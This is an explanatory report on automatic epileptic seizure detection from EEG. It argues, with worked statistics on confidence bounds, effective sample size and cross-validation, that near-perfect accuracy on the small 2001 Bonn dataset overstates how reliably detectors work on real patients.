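# Why near-perfect accuracy on one small EEG benchmark overstates the reliability of seizure detectors

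## Seizures, EEG and how a detector is scored

Seizure detection is the automatic recognition of epileptic seizures, usually in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Researchers have worked on it for decades, often using machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to distinguish seizures from everything else. Many papers report accuracies of 99 or 100 per cent, and many of those use one small public dataset that the University of Bonn released in 2001. The meaning of these figures depends on the program's task and how its makers counted the mistakes.

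### What a seizure looks like

A seizure is a bout of abnormal, excessive and synchronous firing in one or more populations of nerve cells. Between 2 and 5 per cent of people have one in their lifetime, according to *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (Moutonnet, White and colleagues, 2024), a review of 88 papers. Epilepsy is a tendency to have seizures without an outside provocation such as an infection or a drug. Most seizures stop by themselves within two minutes. Some cause convulsions throughout the body, others only impair awareness, and some have no outward signs. Neurologists call the period leading up to a seizure pre-ictal, the seizure itself ictal, the recovery post-ictal and the time between seizures interictal.

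In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, the EEG shows a smooth rhythm of 8 to 12 waves a second at the back of the head. A seizure replaces the ordinary background with a pattern that depends on the type of seizure. In a typical absence seizure (a short lapse of awareness, most common in children), a sharp spike and a tall slow wave repeat about three times a second across the whole head. A seizure that starts deep in the temporal lobe may appear as a regular rhythm of 5 to 9 waves a second over one side.

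Because the shapes vary so much, EEG readers rely largely on change over time. *Seminar in Epileptology* (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), a teaching text, gives the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definition of a seizure. A stretch of EEG is a seizure if it contains epileptic discharges averaging more than 2.5 a second for at least 10 seconds, or any pattern that lasts at least 10 seconds and definitely evolves. To evolve, the pattern must change twice in succession in frequency, shape or location on the head.

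The 10-second minimum is a convention that Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues call arbitrary. Shorter runs get a different name, although experts think the same process produces them. Spikes alone don't identify a seizure either, since people with epilepsy can have them several times a minute between seizures. Trained readers often disagree about such recordings. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* (Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci, 2024) describes how nine specialists labelled 15-second pieces of intensive-care EEG, as seizures or other abnormal patterns, to train a program called SPaRCNet. Any two of them agreed 55 per cent of the time on average. The developers treated the majority vote as the correct label. Every detector's score measures its agreement with labels of this kind.

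### Recording from outside and inside the skull

A scalp EEG normally uses about 20 electrodes in standard positions. Each channel records the voltage between two electrodes, or between one electrode and a common reference, and clinical machines sample it 256 to 512 times a second. For an intracranial EEG, surgeons either lay strips or grids of 50 to 100 electrodes on the surface of the brain or pass 5 to 15 wires through small holes in the skull to reach deeper structures. The operation is risky and expensive, so hospitals rarely do it except to plan epilepsy surgery.

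Electrodes inside the skull and on the scalp record very different signals. *Evolving epileptic activity under focal rhythmic Delta activity* compared simultaneous recordings of the same rhythmic activity and found a median amplitude of 1,061 microvolts inside the skull and 85 on the scalp, about a twelfth. *Surface‐electromyography characteristics of clonic seizures with no scalp‐EEG correlate* reports that at least 6 square centimetres of cortex, and usually more than 10, must be active at once before anything shows on the scalp. Scalp EEG can therefore miss a small seizure. *Lateralization discordance between stereo EEG and scalp EEG in temporal epilepsy* cites a study of 27 patients with both kinds of electrode, in which scalp EEG captured 100 of the 172 seizures recorded inside the skull. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* reports that the share was only a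 third for seizures that left the patient aware or had no symptoms.

Scalp electrodes also pick up blinks, chewing, the heartbeat and mains hum. *AR2, a novel automatic muscle artifact reduction software method* reports that muscle activity obscures the brain's signal in 11 per cent of scalp recordings of seizures, and in up to 70 per cent when the seizure comes from the frontal lobe. Moutonnet and colleagues point out that a program may therefore learn to recognise the shaking that accompanies a seizure instead of the brain activity. They also note that detectors trained on intracranial recordings typically do better than those trained on scalp recordings, so it is worth checking which kind of recording produced any high score.

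### What clinicians want a detector for

One use of a seizure detector is to speed up EEG review. When a hospital monitors a patient for days, a specialist has to look through days of EEG. *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* cites an average of 38 minutes to read 24 hours of recording conventionally, and 44 if it contained seizures. In its own test, readers using software that marked suspicious patterns needed 9 to 15 minutes. Some mistakes are tolerable in this role because a person checks what the detector marks, but a seizure it leaves unmarked may go unread.

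At the bedside, a detector's purpose is to raise an alarm. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) explains that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so nobody sees them without an EEG. It mentions 23 emergency patients found to have prolonged seizures without convulsions, 10 of whom were diagnosed more than 24 hours after admission. Such delays matter because long seizures can injure the brain. Continuous recording alone does not prevent them if a specialist looks at the EEG only later.

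The third use is counting seizures at home. Doctors adjust drugs, and drug trials measure success, largely from patients' diaries, but patients often do not notice or remember their seizures. Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, gave ten adults an electrode under the skin behind the ear and recorded for a median of more than 14 months. The implants captured 754 seizures, and 52 per cent of them were missing from the diaries. In addition, 140 diary entries, or 27 per cent of all entries, matched no seizure that the reviewers could find in the EEG. A specialist taking 38 minutes to read each day of EEG would need about 1,900 hours for the almost 72,000 hours of recordings, so the researchers had software pick out candidates for people to check.

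### Three tasks under one name

Papers on seizure detection conflate at least three tasks. In the simplest, someone has already cut recordings into short segments and labelled each one, and the program classifies each segment separately as "seizure" or "not seizure". The dataset's creators also choose what proportion of the segments come from seizures. A dataset from the American University of Beirut, for instance, holds 3,895 one-second segments from seizures and the same number from other times.

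Finding seizures in a continuous recording involves more than labelling segments. The program receives hours or days of EEG, including sleep, meals and loose electrodes, and must return a list of when each seizure started and how long it lasted. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026) set this task in an open competition, described in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*. The entries show that labelling segments is one component of the task. Nearly every program of this kind contains a segment classifier, which slides a window of a few seconds to a few minutes along the recording and classifies each position. Further steps then smooth the results, merge neighbouring detections and discard very short ones. A paper can therefore test the classifier without building the rest.

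Prediction means warning of a seizure before it begins, using only the pre-ictal EEG, whereas a detector can also use the EEG recorded during the seizure. Kerr and colleagues describe a shift in seizure prediction from yes-or-no predictions to forecasts, which, like a weather forecast, give a high or low risk for a coming period. Detection and prediction are easily confused. Moutonnet and colleagues excluded prediction studies from their review, but at one point they call Neureka, a 2020 competition, a prediction challenge, although its entrants were marking seizures that had already happened.

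### Training, test and cross-validation

A machine-learning program contains adjustable numbers, from a handful to many millions. During training, an algorithm tunes them until the program's answers fit the labels in a training set as well as possible. A good fit proves little, because a flexible enough program can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set and score the finished program on it. They often use a third set to make larger choices, such as which type of model to use. Most machine-learning researchers call this third set "validation" and the one used for the final score "test". Kerr and colleagues swap the two terms, so it is worth checking which set a paper's score comes from.

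A fixed test set is wasteful when there is little data, so most small studies use k-fold cross-validation instead. With 200 segments and k = 10, for example, the developers split the segments into ten parts of 20. They train a program on nine parts (180 segments) and test it on the tenth, then start again from scratch with a different part held back, until each part has been the test set once. This gives one answer for each of the 200 segments, from a program that did not train on that segment, and the developers pool the answers into one score. The score evaluates the training method rather than a single program, because the procedure produces ten slightly different programs.

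This procedure doesn't specify how to divide the data into parts. Some developers assign each segment separately. Others keep all the data from one person in the same part, so that the program is always tested on people whose data it wasn't trained on. When each part contains only one person, this is called leave-one-patient-out. In every version, using the test data in any earlier step is an error called data leakage.

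### Counting right and wrong answers

An example from Kerr and colleagues makes the usual measures easy to compare. A patient in hospital has 10 minutes of seizure in a day, and a program labels each of the day's 1,440 minutes. The table scores two programs on that day. One never flags a seizure. The other is an invented but plausible detector that flags 8 of the 10 seizure minutes and wrongly flags 14 of the other 1,430.

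| | What it counts | Never fires | Working detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | seizure minutes flagged | 0 | 8 |
| False negatives | seizure minutes missed | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | other minutes flagged | 0 | 14 |
| True negatives | other minutes left unflagged | 1,430 | 1,416 |
| Accuracy | correct answers out of all minutes | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Sensitivity | flagged share of seizure minutes | 0% | 80% |
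| Specificity | unflagged share of other minutes | 100% | 99.0% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | undefined | 36% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision | 0 | 0.50 |

The program that does nothing has the higher accuracy. It is wrong for only 10 minutes of the day, but those minutes contain the seizures that the electrodes are there to record. When one class is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on performance on the common class. On the Beirut segments, half of which are seizures, the same program would score 50 per cent.

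Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one class only, so the balance of the dataset does not affect them directly. It does affect precision, which is the probability that a nurse responding to an alarm will find a seizure. The F1 score combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS/(P + S), which is low if either is low. If a detector flags nothing, precision is zero divided by zero, which Dan and colleagues set to zero.

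These figures also depend on the detector's threshold. Most detectors compute a score for each segment and flag the segment if its score passes the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false flags but more missed seizures, so a sensitivity reported without a specificity or a false-alarm rate is very little evidence of how well a detector works.

Clinicians, however, count seizures rather than minutes. If the 10 minutes in the example were two five-minute seizures and the detector missed only the first minute of each, its sensitivity would be 80 per cent by minutes but 100 per cent by seizures, because it detected both. Event-based scoring counts seizures, though papers differ in their rules for matching detections to seizures. False alarms per day are the number of separate wrong detections in 24 hours of recording. The 14 wrong minutes would be 14 false alarms if they were scattered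 over the day, but only one if they were consecutive.

Studies still report accuracy for most of the detectors in the tables of Moutonnet and colleagues, who note that the values reach 100 per cent. Researchers have most often obtained such values on the Bonn dataset, which contains 500 single-channel segments of 23.6 seconds. Dan and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Miltiadous and colleagues that lists 89 studies on the Bonn data, against 20 on CHB-MIT, a public collection of long scalp recordings from children and young people in Boston. This report examines the claim, inferred from such results, that a program which correctly labels 99 to 100 per cent of one small dataset will reliably recognise seizures in patients.

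## 2001: The Bonn recordings and how much ten people can show

*Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series* (Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues, 2001), which introduced the Bonn dataset, compared five kinds of EEG to find out how far each differs from random noise. It did not try to detect seizures. Its question came from chaos theory, which studies systems that follow simple rules but behave erratically. Some earlier researchers had reported chaos in the EEG during seizures and sleep, while others had concluded that filtered noise described the EEG of healthy people just as well. Researchers could not tell whether the brain signals differed or whether the laboratories had just used different equipment and settings. Andrzejak and colleagues therefore used one amplifier system and one set of analysis parameters throughout.

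For every segment of EEG, the researchers' program generated 39 surrogates, which are artificial signals with the same voltage values and almost the same mix of frequencies, but otherwise random. It then measured how well the past of each signal predicted its near future. A segment more predictable than all 39 of its surrogates counted as a sign of structure beyond filtered noise. Chance alone would produce two or three such segments in 100. The researchers found 4 among 100 segments from healthy people with open eyes, 9 with closed eyes, 14 and 37 in two sets from patients between seizures, and 89 during seizures. They trained no classifier and reported no accuracy figure.

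The recordings' later use as a benchmark goes back to the last entry in the paper's reference list, which contains a web address for the EEG segments and an invitation to other groups to contribute more.

### Five sets of 100 segments

Each set holds 100 of the 23.6-second segments, and each segment consists of 4,096 voltage readings at 173.61 per second.

| Set | Files | People | Electrodes | State |
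|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | five healthy volunteers | scalp | awake, eyes open |
| B | O | the same volunteers | scalp | awake, eyes closed |
| C | N | patients with epilepsy | inside the skull, in the hippocampus opposite the seizure source | between seizures |
| D | F | patients with epilepsy | inside the skull, in the hippocampus where the seizures start | between seizures |
| E | S | patients with epilepsy | inside the skull, wherever the seizure showed | during seizures |

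The patients for sets C, D and E were five people from the hospital's archive of examinations done before epilepsy surgery. Surgeons had removed one hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from each of them, and all five had stopped having seizures. The study used this outcome to confirm that doctors had found the true source of the seizures, so sets C and D have unusually reliable labels for where the electrodes were in relation to that source.

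The 500 segments last 3 hours and 17 minutes in total, including 39 minutes of seizure segments. In *EEG datasets for seizure detection and prediction*, Wong, Simmons and colleagues (2023) compared ten public collections, including one from Helsinki with 460 seizures from 79 newborns. They could not give a number of seizures for Bonn, so they counted segments instead.

The public files also differ slightly from the paper's description. Andrzejak and colleagues filtered out frequencies above 40 Hz before their analysis. The public files were not filtered this way and contain frequencies up to 85 Hz, according to University Hospital Bonn's page *EEG Data Download*.

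### What the selection removed

Andrzejak and colleagues inspected long multichannel recordings by eye for artifacts, such as muscle activity and eye movements, and cut the segments from clean stretches. A program trained on these segments never has to distinguish a seizure from chewing or a loose electrode. Some later users count the screening in the dataset's favour. *RDPNet*, a 2025 paper on a neural network for epileptic EEG, presents it as a guarantee of a high signal-to-noise ratio and the dataset as a standard reference. Clean data help when comparing two algorithms under identical conditions, but in a hospital no one removes the artifacts before the detector runs.

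The choice of electrodes also made the seizure segments clearer. For set E, the researchers took segments from all recording sites that showed seizure activity. Someone who already knew that a seizure was under way had therefore picked the channels where it was visible, leaving out electrodes it had not reached. Wong and colleagues point out that detectors score higher on preselected channels and that such data are less like real recordings.

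This choice also means that two files in set E could contain the same seconds of the same seizure, recorded a short distance apart. A seizure usually reaches several electrodes at once, and the patients had electrodes in both hippocampi and on the surface of the brain. Andrzejak and colleagues do not say whether set E contains such pairs.

The researchers also tested whether each segment was stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stayed roughly constant over time. They divided each segment into 16 pieces of about 1.5 seconds, calculated the average size of the voltage swings and the centre of the frequency spectrum for each piece, and measured how much these two values varied across the pieces. They rejected a segment if either variation fell outside the range found in its 39 surrogates. Surrogates are stationary by construction, so the test mainly removes signals whose strength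 or rhythm drifts.

The stationarity test was sensible for the original question, because drift can imitate the kind of structure the researchers were looking for. But it is an awkward filter for a seizure benchmark, because EEG readers recognise seizures largely by how they evolve. The test favours steady stretches of a seizure and rejects those that evolve most obviously. Some evolution probably remains, since Andrzejak and colleagues warn that the test is neither highly sensitive nor highly specific. They do not say how many candidate segments failed it.

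A last step trimmed each segment so that its start and end matched in voltage and slope, which avoids false frequencies in the analysis. The trimming removed less than two seconds of signal and matters little here.

Each file is therefore either entirely seizure or entirely seizure-free. None shows a seizure starting or stopping, or includes the minutes before and after. A detector is never tested on a window that contains both background and seizure, as it would be in a continuous recording. Seizures are also overrepresented. They make up a fifth of the Bonn segments, or half if a study compares set E with only one other set, whereas Wong and colleagues put them at less than 1 per cent of recorded EEG in general.

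These choices suited a comparison of brain states, but they also make the segments easier to classify. So does the difference between scalp and intracranial electrodes.

### No patient behind the file names

Each public file is named with a letter for its set and a number, such as S056. Neither University Hospital Bonn nor the 2001 paper provides a key linking the numbers to people or seizures. Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues (2023) deposited a second copy of the data in a Catalan research repository under the paper's title, but it lists only the files and their sizes, with no information about patients. Wong and colleagues also found no way to tell the patients apart, and they advise against using the dataset to build patient-specific detectors.

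The number of seizure segments from each patient is unknown. Each of the five patients may have supplied 20, or one may have supplied most of them. Andrzejak and colleagues do not state that all five contributed to every set.

Developers therefore cannot split the seizure segments by patient using the published information. A developer could hold out a run of consecutive file numbers and hope that they belong to one person, but neither the paper nor the download pages explain the order of the files. Developers can divide the segments at random, but this almost certainly puts the same patients in both the training and test sets. Suppose that each patient supplied 20 seizure segments and that a developer uses ten-fold cross-validation with ten seizure segments in each part. Each part then holds at most ten of a patient's segments, so the program always trains on at least ten other seizure segments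 from the patient it is tested on. In a popular version of the files, which cuts them into one-second pieces, a random split can even put parts of a single segment in both sets.

Testing a program on the same people it was trained on does not necessarily produce a high score. The program might have done equally well on new people, but there is no way to tell from the Bonn files alone.

### A hundred segments without a miss

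If a detector flags all 100 seizure segments in set E, its measured sensitivity is 100 per cent, but a slightly worse detector could have had the same result by luck. A confidence bound gives the lowest true sensitivity that is reasonably consistent with that result.

Let s be the detector's true sensitivity, the share it would find among an unlimited supply of similar segments. If the segments are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is s multiplied by itself 100 times, or s^100. With a true sensitivity of 99 per cent, this chance is 37 per cent, so a perfect score would be no surprise. With 97 per cent it is just under 5 per cent. The usual convention is to rule out values that would produce so good a result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting s^100 = 0.05 gives

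s = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.970.

The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on sensitivity is therefore about 97 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same calculation to find an upper limit on the true risk in small drug trials where no patient has a side effect. For n patients, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut but warns that no observed harm does not mean no risk.

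The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails when the measured score is perfect. It estimates uncertainty from p(1 − p), where p is the score, so at p = 1 the interval has no width. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several formulas in simulations of text classifiers, for which the arithmetic is the same. With high scores and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook formula's 95 per cent intervals often contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time, and sometimes 60 per cent or less. Intervals from the exact method, whose one-sided form gives the 97 per cent bound, contained it at least 95 per cent of the time.

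Specificity can be calculated in a similar way from the other 400 segments. If the detector flags none of them, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/400), or 99.3 per cent. A day contains about 3,660 stretches of 23.6 seconds, and a detector at the lower bound would wrongly flag about 27 of them. Even a perfect result on these 400 segments therefore cannot rule out a false detection roughly every hour.

These are the most favourable readings of a perfect score. A sensitivity of at least 97 per cent would be a strong result if the 100 seizure segments were independent samples of the seizures a detector will be used on. But the segments came from at most five people, which changes the calculation.

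### Five patients without a failure

A hospital that buys a detector will use it on new patients, so the natural way to judge the detector is to count how many patients it works for.

Say that a detector "works" for a patient if it flags all of that patient's seizure segments, and that it works for a share q of all patients. The chance that it works for five patients picked at random is q^5. Setting this to 0.05 gives

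q = 0.05^(1/5) = 0.549.

A perfect result in five patients is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a detector that fails in 45 per cent of patients. A detector that works for only 70 per cent of people would succeed in all five about one time in six. The 3/n shortcut is too inaccurate for a sample this small, since it would put the lower bound on the success rate at 40 per cent instead of 55. A developer would need 29 patients without a failure to raise that bound to 90 per cent, and 59 to raise it to 95 per cent.

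| Bound to be reached | Units needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 55% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 97% | 99 |

The 55 per cent figure rests on two assumptions that make the Bonn results look better than they are. One is that the five patients represent patients in general. All five had seizures from one hippocampus and were cured by its removal, so at best the bound applies to people like them, and not to children with absence seizures or patients in intensive care.

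The other assumption is that the program had not been trained on recordings from the five patients. With the usual random split, it has trained on recordings from all of them, so the test includes no new patients. Strictly speaking, the score then gives no bound for new patients. A patient-level split could have supported the 55 per cent figure, but the labels needed to make one did not exist.

In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) base the rule behind this on what will be new when the model is used. Recordings are the right unit if the model will be used on new recordings from known people, but if it will be used on new people, 600 pieces of EEG from 30 people count as 30 units.

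### Between a hundred and five

Counting only patients may understate the evidence. A detector that finds one of a patient's seizures can still miss the next, so a second segment from the same patient adds some information. The 100 segments are equivalent to somewhere between five and 100 independent ones. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the actual data.

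The derivation needs only the variance of an average. Suppose there are n segments, with m from each patient. Score each segment 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of a single score v. If all n scores are independent, the variance of their average is v/n. Now let any two scores from the same patient have correlation r, while scores from different patients remain independent. Each segment has m − 1 partners from the same patient, and each partner adds a covariance of rv. The sum of all scores then has variance

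nv + n(m − 1)rv = nv(1 + (m − 1)r),

and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(v/n)(1 + (m − 1)r).

The factor in the second bracket is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. An average of independent scores would have this same variance if there were only

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

of them. This is the effective sample size.

The correlation r describes how much the detector's successes and failures cluster by patient, not how similar two EEG traces look. It is 1 if the detector is right or wrong for whole patients at a time, and 0 if each patient has the same mixture of hits and misses.

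For Bonn, both m and r have to be assumed. If each person contributed the same number of seizure segments, m is 20. With r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 100 segments carry as much information as 9.5 independent ones. The table shows other values, again for a detector that misses no seizure segments. The lower bounds in the last column are approximate because they are calculated by putting the effective sample size into the formula.

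| Assumed correlation r | Effective number of segments | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 14.9 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% |

Published examples do not establish which row is right. Baygin and colleagues use a correlation of 0.6 in an EEG illustration, where 600 segments from 30 people are equivalent to about 48 independent segments. Anglin simulates a good text classifier with a correlation of about 0.1 and calls that moderate. At 0.1 the Bonn bound would still be 92 per cent, which is some defence of the benchmark. But neither number comes from seizure detectors, and r could well be higher where several files show the same seizure.

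The effective sample is even smaller if patients supplied unequal numbers of segments. If one patient had supplied 60 of the seizure segments and the other four 10 each, a correlation of 0.5 would leave an effective sample of 4.9, less than the number of patients. Anglin also adjusts the effective sample size according to the number of people minus one, because variation between patients is hard to estimate from so few of them. For a one-sided bound with five patients contributing equally and r = 0.5, this correction reduces the effective sample from 9.5 to about 5.7 and the lower bound from 73 to 59 per cent.

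Measuring r would be better than assuming it, but r cannot be measured from a perfect score, even when the patients are known. The correlation compares variation between patients with variation within them, and there is no variation of either kind when every answer is right. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) presents a more general method for calculating intervals for accuracy, F1 and similar measures from clustered data, without assuming a form for the correlation. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored the clustering underestimated the uncertainty. But the theory explicitly excludes scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and the method requires knowing which segments belong together. The Bonn files do not provide that information, and the most celebrated Bonn results are also excluded because they are scores of 100 per cent.

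### Error bars in cross-validation

Few developers calculate any of these bounds. Many report the spread of scores across the parts of a cross-validation, such as "99.6 ± 0.5 per cent", to show uncertainty. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, examined how well such figures show uncertainty in brain imaging, where small samples are also common.

Varoquaux simulated two groups of data points and a classifier whose true accuracy was 75 per cent. For each dataset, he compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new points. With 100 samples, errors of about 10 percentage points in either direction were not unusual, and real brain images gave similar errors. The arithmetic of coin tosses gives an error of 7 points for 100 independent samples. Varoquaux calls this the best case, because real samples are often correlated and training adds more variation.

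These numbers do not apply directly to scores near 100 per cent, which vary less by chance. For a true accuracy of 99 per cent and 100 independent samples, the standard error is only 1 percentage point. Varoquaux's finding about the spread across parts still applies. Any two training sets in a cross-validation share most of their data, so the scores are not independent, and error bars based on their spread were no more than about 70 per cent of the proper width. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of programs that predict the effects of drug molecules, adapted his simulation to a different measure of performance and also found that the error bars were often too narrow. The problem is extreme if a detector scores 100 per cent on every part of the Bonn data, because the spread, and therefore the error bar, is then zero.

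Repeating the cross-validation with new random divisions does not help much. Baygin and colleagues explain that repetition shows how far the score depends on a particular division of the data, but it adds no patients. A hundred repetitions on the Bonn files would give a steadier estimate of the score, but it would still be based on the same five people's seizures.

Trying many analyses on a small dataset can also produce misleadingly high accuracy. In another experiment, Varoquaux took brain scans from one person who was looking at faces or places and reversed the labels in half of the sessions, so that no program should have been able to beat 50 per cent. He then ran almost 50 ordinary variants of the analysis. The scores stayed between 44 and 52 per cent with all 12 sessions, but some reached 71 per cent with only four. A researcher who tried the variants on four sessions and published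 only the best result would have reported 71 per cent accuracy when the expected score was 50.

Seizures do differ from background EEG, so the Bonn scores reflect a real difference. But Bonn papers often differ from one another by fractions of a per cent, which on 500 segments means one or two files, and dozens of teams have tuned their programs on the same files. Publication also favours high scores. Varoquaux found that across several reviews of brain-imaging studies, reported accuracy tended to fall as the number of subjects rose, although more varied patients in the larger studies could explain part of the decline. Wong and colleagues suspect that small or poorly designed EEG datasets may similarly attract more citations because the results on them look more impressive.

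## 2004 onwards: Classifiers reach 99 to 100 per cent on the Bonn recordings

Other researchers soon used the Bonn recordings to train programs that separate seizure segments from the rest. Tzallas, Tsipouras and Fotiadis (2007) list eight earlier results on these files in *Automatic Seizure Detection Based on Time-Frequency Analysis and Artificial Neural Networks*. Six of them compare only set A (healthy volunteers with open eyes) with set E (seizures). Nigam and Graupe reported the earliest in 2004, with 97.2 per cent accuracy. Srinivasan and colleagues reported the highest in 2005, with 99.6 per cent, and Tzallas and colleagues then reached 100 per cent.

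Their list includes only methods tested on the same data, because other results would not have been comparable. This rule helps explain how the dataset became a standard, since anyone who wanted to compare a new method with the old ones had to test it on the same 500 files. Of the 190 studies in the 2023 review by Miltiadous and colleagues, 89 (almost half) used Bonn alone, 20 used CHB-MIT alone, 16 used other datasets and 65 used combinations. Dan and colleagues point out that such reviews cannot be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in their data, measures and test procedures.

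### How the programs work

Most of these programs filter the signal, split it into frequency bands, summarise each band in a few numbers called features, and pass the features to a classifier. *Impact of Signal Segmentation on EEG-Based Seizure Detection*, a 2025 conference paper by Ikizler and Ekim, describes a typical example.

Filtering removes frequencies that developers consider irrelevant or noisy. *A high-performance seizure detection algorithm based on Discrete Wavelet Transform (DWT)* (2017), for instance, describes a filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz. Some developers also remove everything above 40 Hz, as in the 2001 study.

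A discrete wavelet transform then splits the signal into a fast half and a slow half, and repeats the split on the slow half. Unlike an ordinary frequency spectrum, it also shows when each frequency occurs. Ikizler and Ekim split the signal four times, which at the Bonn sampling rate gives five bands of roughly 43–87, 22–43, 11–22, 5–11 and 0–5 Hz. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the values in each band, so ten numbers replace the 4,096 voltage readings. The standard deviation measures how strongly the signal swings within a band.

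Another popular feature is line length, which is the total up-and-down distance that the trace covers. *Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection Exploiting an Ultra-Low-Complexity Algorithm–Hardware Co-Design Approach* defines it as the sum of the absolute differences between consecutive readings. For readings x[1] to x[N], this is

L = |x[2] − x[1]| + |x[3] − x[2]| + … + |x[N] − x[N−1]|.

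A steady wave that swings between −A and +A covers a distance of 4A in each cycle, so at f cycles per second its line length over T seconds is about 4AfT. Doubling either the amplitude or the frequency doubles the line length, and many seizures raise at least one of them. A 2020 survey, *A review of epileptic seizure detection using machine learning classifiers*, recommends line length and mentions that some researchers use it as their only feature. In 2010, Guo and colleagues calculated it for each wavelet band and passed the results to a neural network. *From epilepsy seizures classification to detection* (Darankoum, Villalba and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network reached 98 per cent accuracy on the Bonn data.

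Ikizler and Ekim use a random forest classifier, a collection of decision trees that each compare features with thresholds and then vote. They test it with ten-fold cross-validation, randomly splitting the data into ten parts.

Papers from 2026 still follow much the same design. Al Shiam, Al Farid and colleagues (*Hilbert-domain sub-band feature framework for EEG-based seizure detection*, 2026) cut each Bonn segment in half, filter the halves into six bands and calculate ten features for each band. Tabibu and Abhyankar (*Benchmarking Lightweight Machine Learning Models for Epileptic Seizure Recognition*, 2026) use the version of the files cut into 11,500 one-second pieces. Lu, Lou and colleagues (*XGBoost Classification of Epileptic EEG Using Nonlinear Dynamical Features and SHAP*, 2026) calculate nine measures of irregularity and complexity, and keep all pieces of a segment on the same side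 of the split.

| Year | Study | Sets compared | Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Nigam and Graupe | A / E | – | 97.2% |
| 2007 | Tzallas and colleagues | A / E | random halves, ten times | 100% |
| 2007 | Tzallas and colleagues | A, B, C, D / E | random halves, ten times | 99.28% |
| 2025 | Ikizler and Ekim | A / E | random ten-fold | 100% |
| 2026 | Tabibu and Abhyankar | A, B, C, D / E, in one-second pieces | random 80/20 | 98.04% |
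| 2026 | Al Shiam and colleagues | healthy or interictal / E, in half segments | repeated 15-fold | 99.27% |
| 2026 | Lu and colleagues | A, B / C, D / E | 70/15/15 by whole segment | 93.3–97.5% |

The dash means that Tzallas and colleagues give no split for the 2004 result. Their text reports 97.73 per cent for E against the other four sets and 99.28 per cent for A, D and E as three classes, but their class-by-class results show that these figures are swapped, so the third row gives 99.28 per cent. In the best setting for E against the rest, the networks correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of the 400 non-seizure segments and 98.4 per cent of the 100 seizure segments, for an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 99.5 + 0.2 × 98.4 = 99.28 per cent. The same check works for the other settings.

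### What else differs between the sets

Set A comes from healthy people with scalp electrodes, while set E contains seizures from patients with electrodes inside the skull. A program could therefore score 100 per cent on A against E by recognising the person's group, the type of electrode or the seizure, and the score would not show which. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels combine differences in "subject population, recording location, and brain state".

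Ikizler and Ekim tested 16 combinations of sets, including several without seizures, so their results give some idea of how much these other differences matter. The table shows their results for five of the pairs, using uncut segments. The spectrum features in the fourth column describe how a segment's power is distributed over frequencies.

| Sets | Different people and electrode type? | Seizures in one set? | Accuracy, spectrum features | Accuracy, wavelet features |
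|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / E | yes | yes | 100% | 99.5% |
| A / D | yes | no | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| C / E | no | yes | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| A / B | no | no | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| C / D | no | no | 83.0% | 68.0% |

Neither A nor D contains a seizure, yet the program separates them with 99 per cent accuracy. With spectrum features, replacing the seizures in E with seizure-free recordings from the same patients lowers accuracy by just one percentage point. Set D contains epileptic discharges between seizures, which may help the program. But a program could score 99 per cent on A–E without being able to recognise seizures.

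The C–E result limits this criticism. Both sets come from the same hospital patients with electrodes inside the skull, and the program still reaches 98.5 per cent. *A high-performance seizure detection algorithm* also leaves out the healthy volunteers and reaches 99.33 per cent accuracy for C and D against E. The comparison of D with E is perhaps the most relevant to a patient, because set D comes from where the seizures start. Even simple linear classifiers separate one-second windows from these two sets with roughly 96 per cent accuracy. The seizure segments are therefore easy to recognise even when the person and electrode type stay the same. The electrode positions still differ somewhat, since Andrzejak and colleagues took C and D only from wires in the hippocampus but E also from strips on the surface of the brain.

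Some papers make the task harder by requiring the program to identify which of the five sets a recording comes from. Ikizler and Ekim's accuracy then falls to 87.2 per cent with spectrum features and 82.4 per cent with wavelet features, against 20 per cent for guessing. The program now also has to tell open eyes from closed eyes and one hippocampus from the other. The A–B and C–D rows show that these are the difficult pairs, so the lower accuracy does not make this a stricter seizure test.

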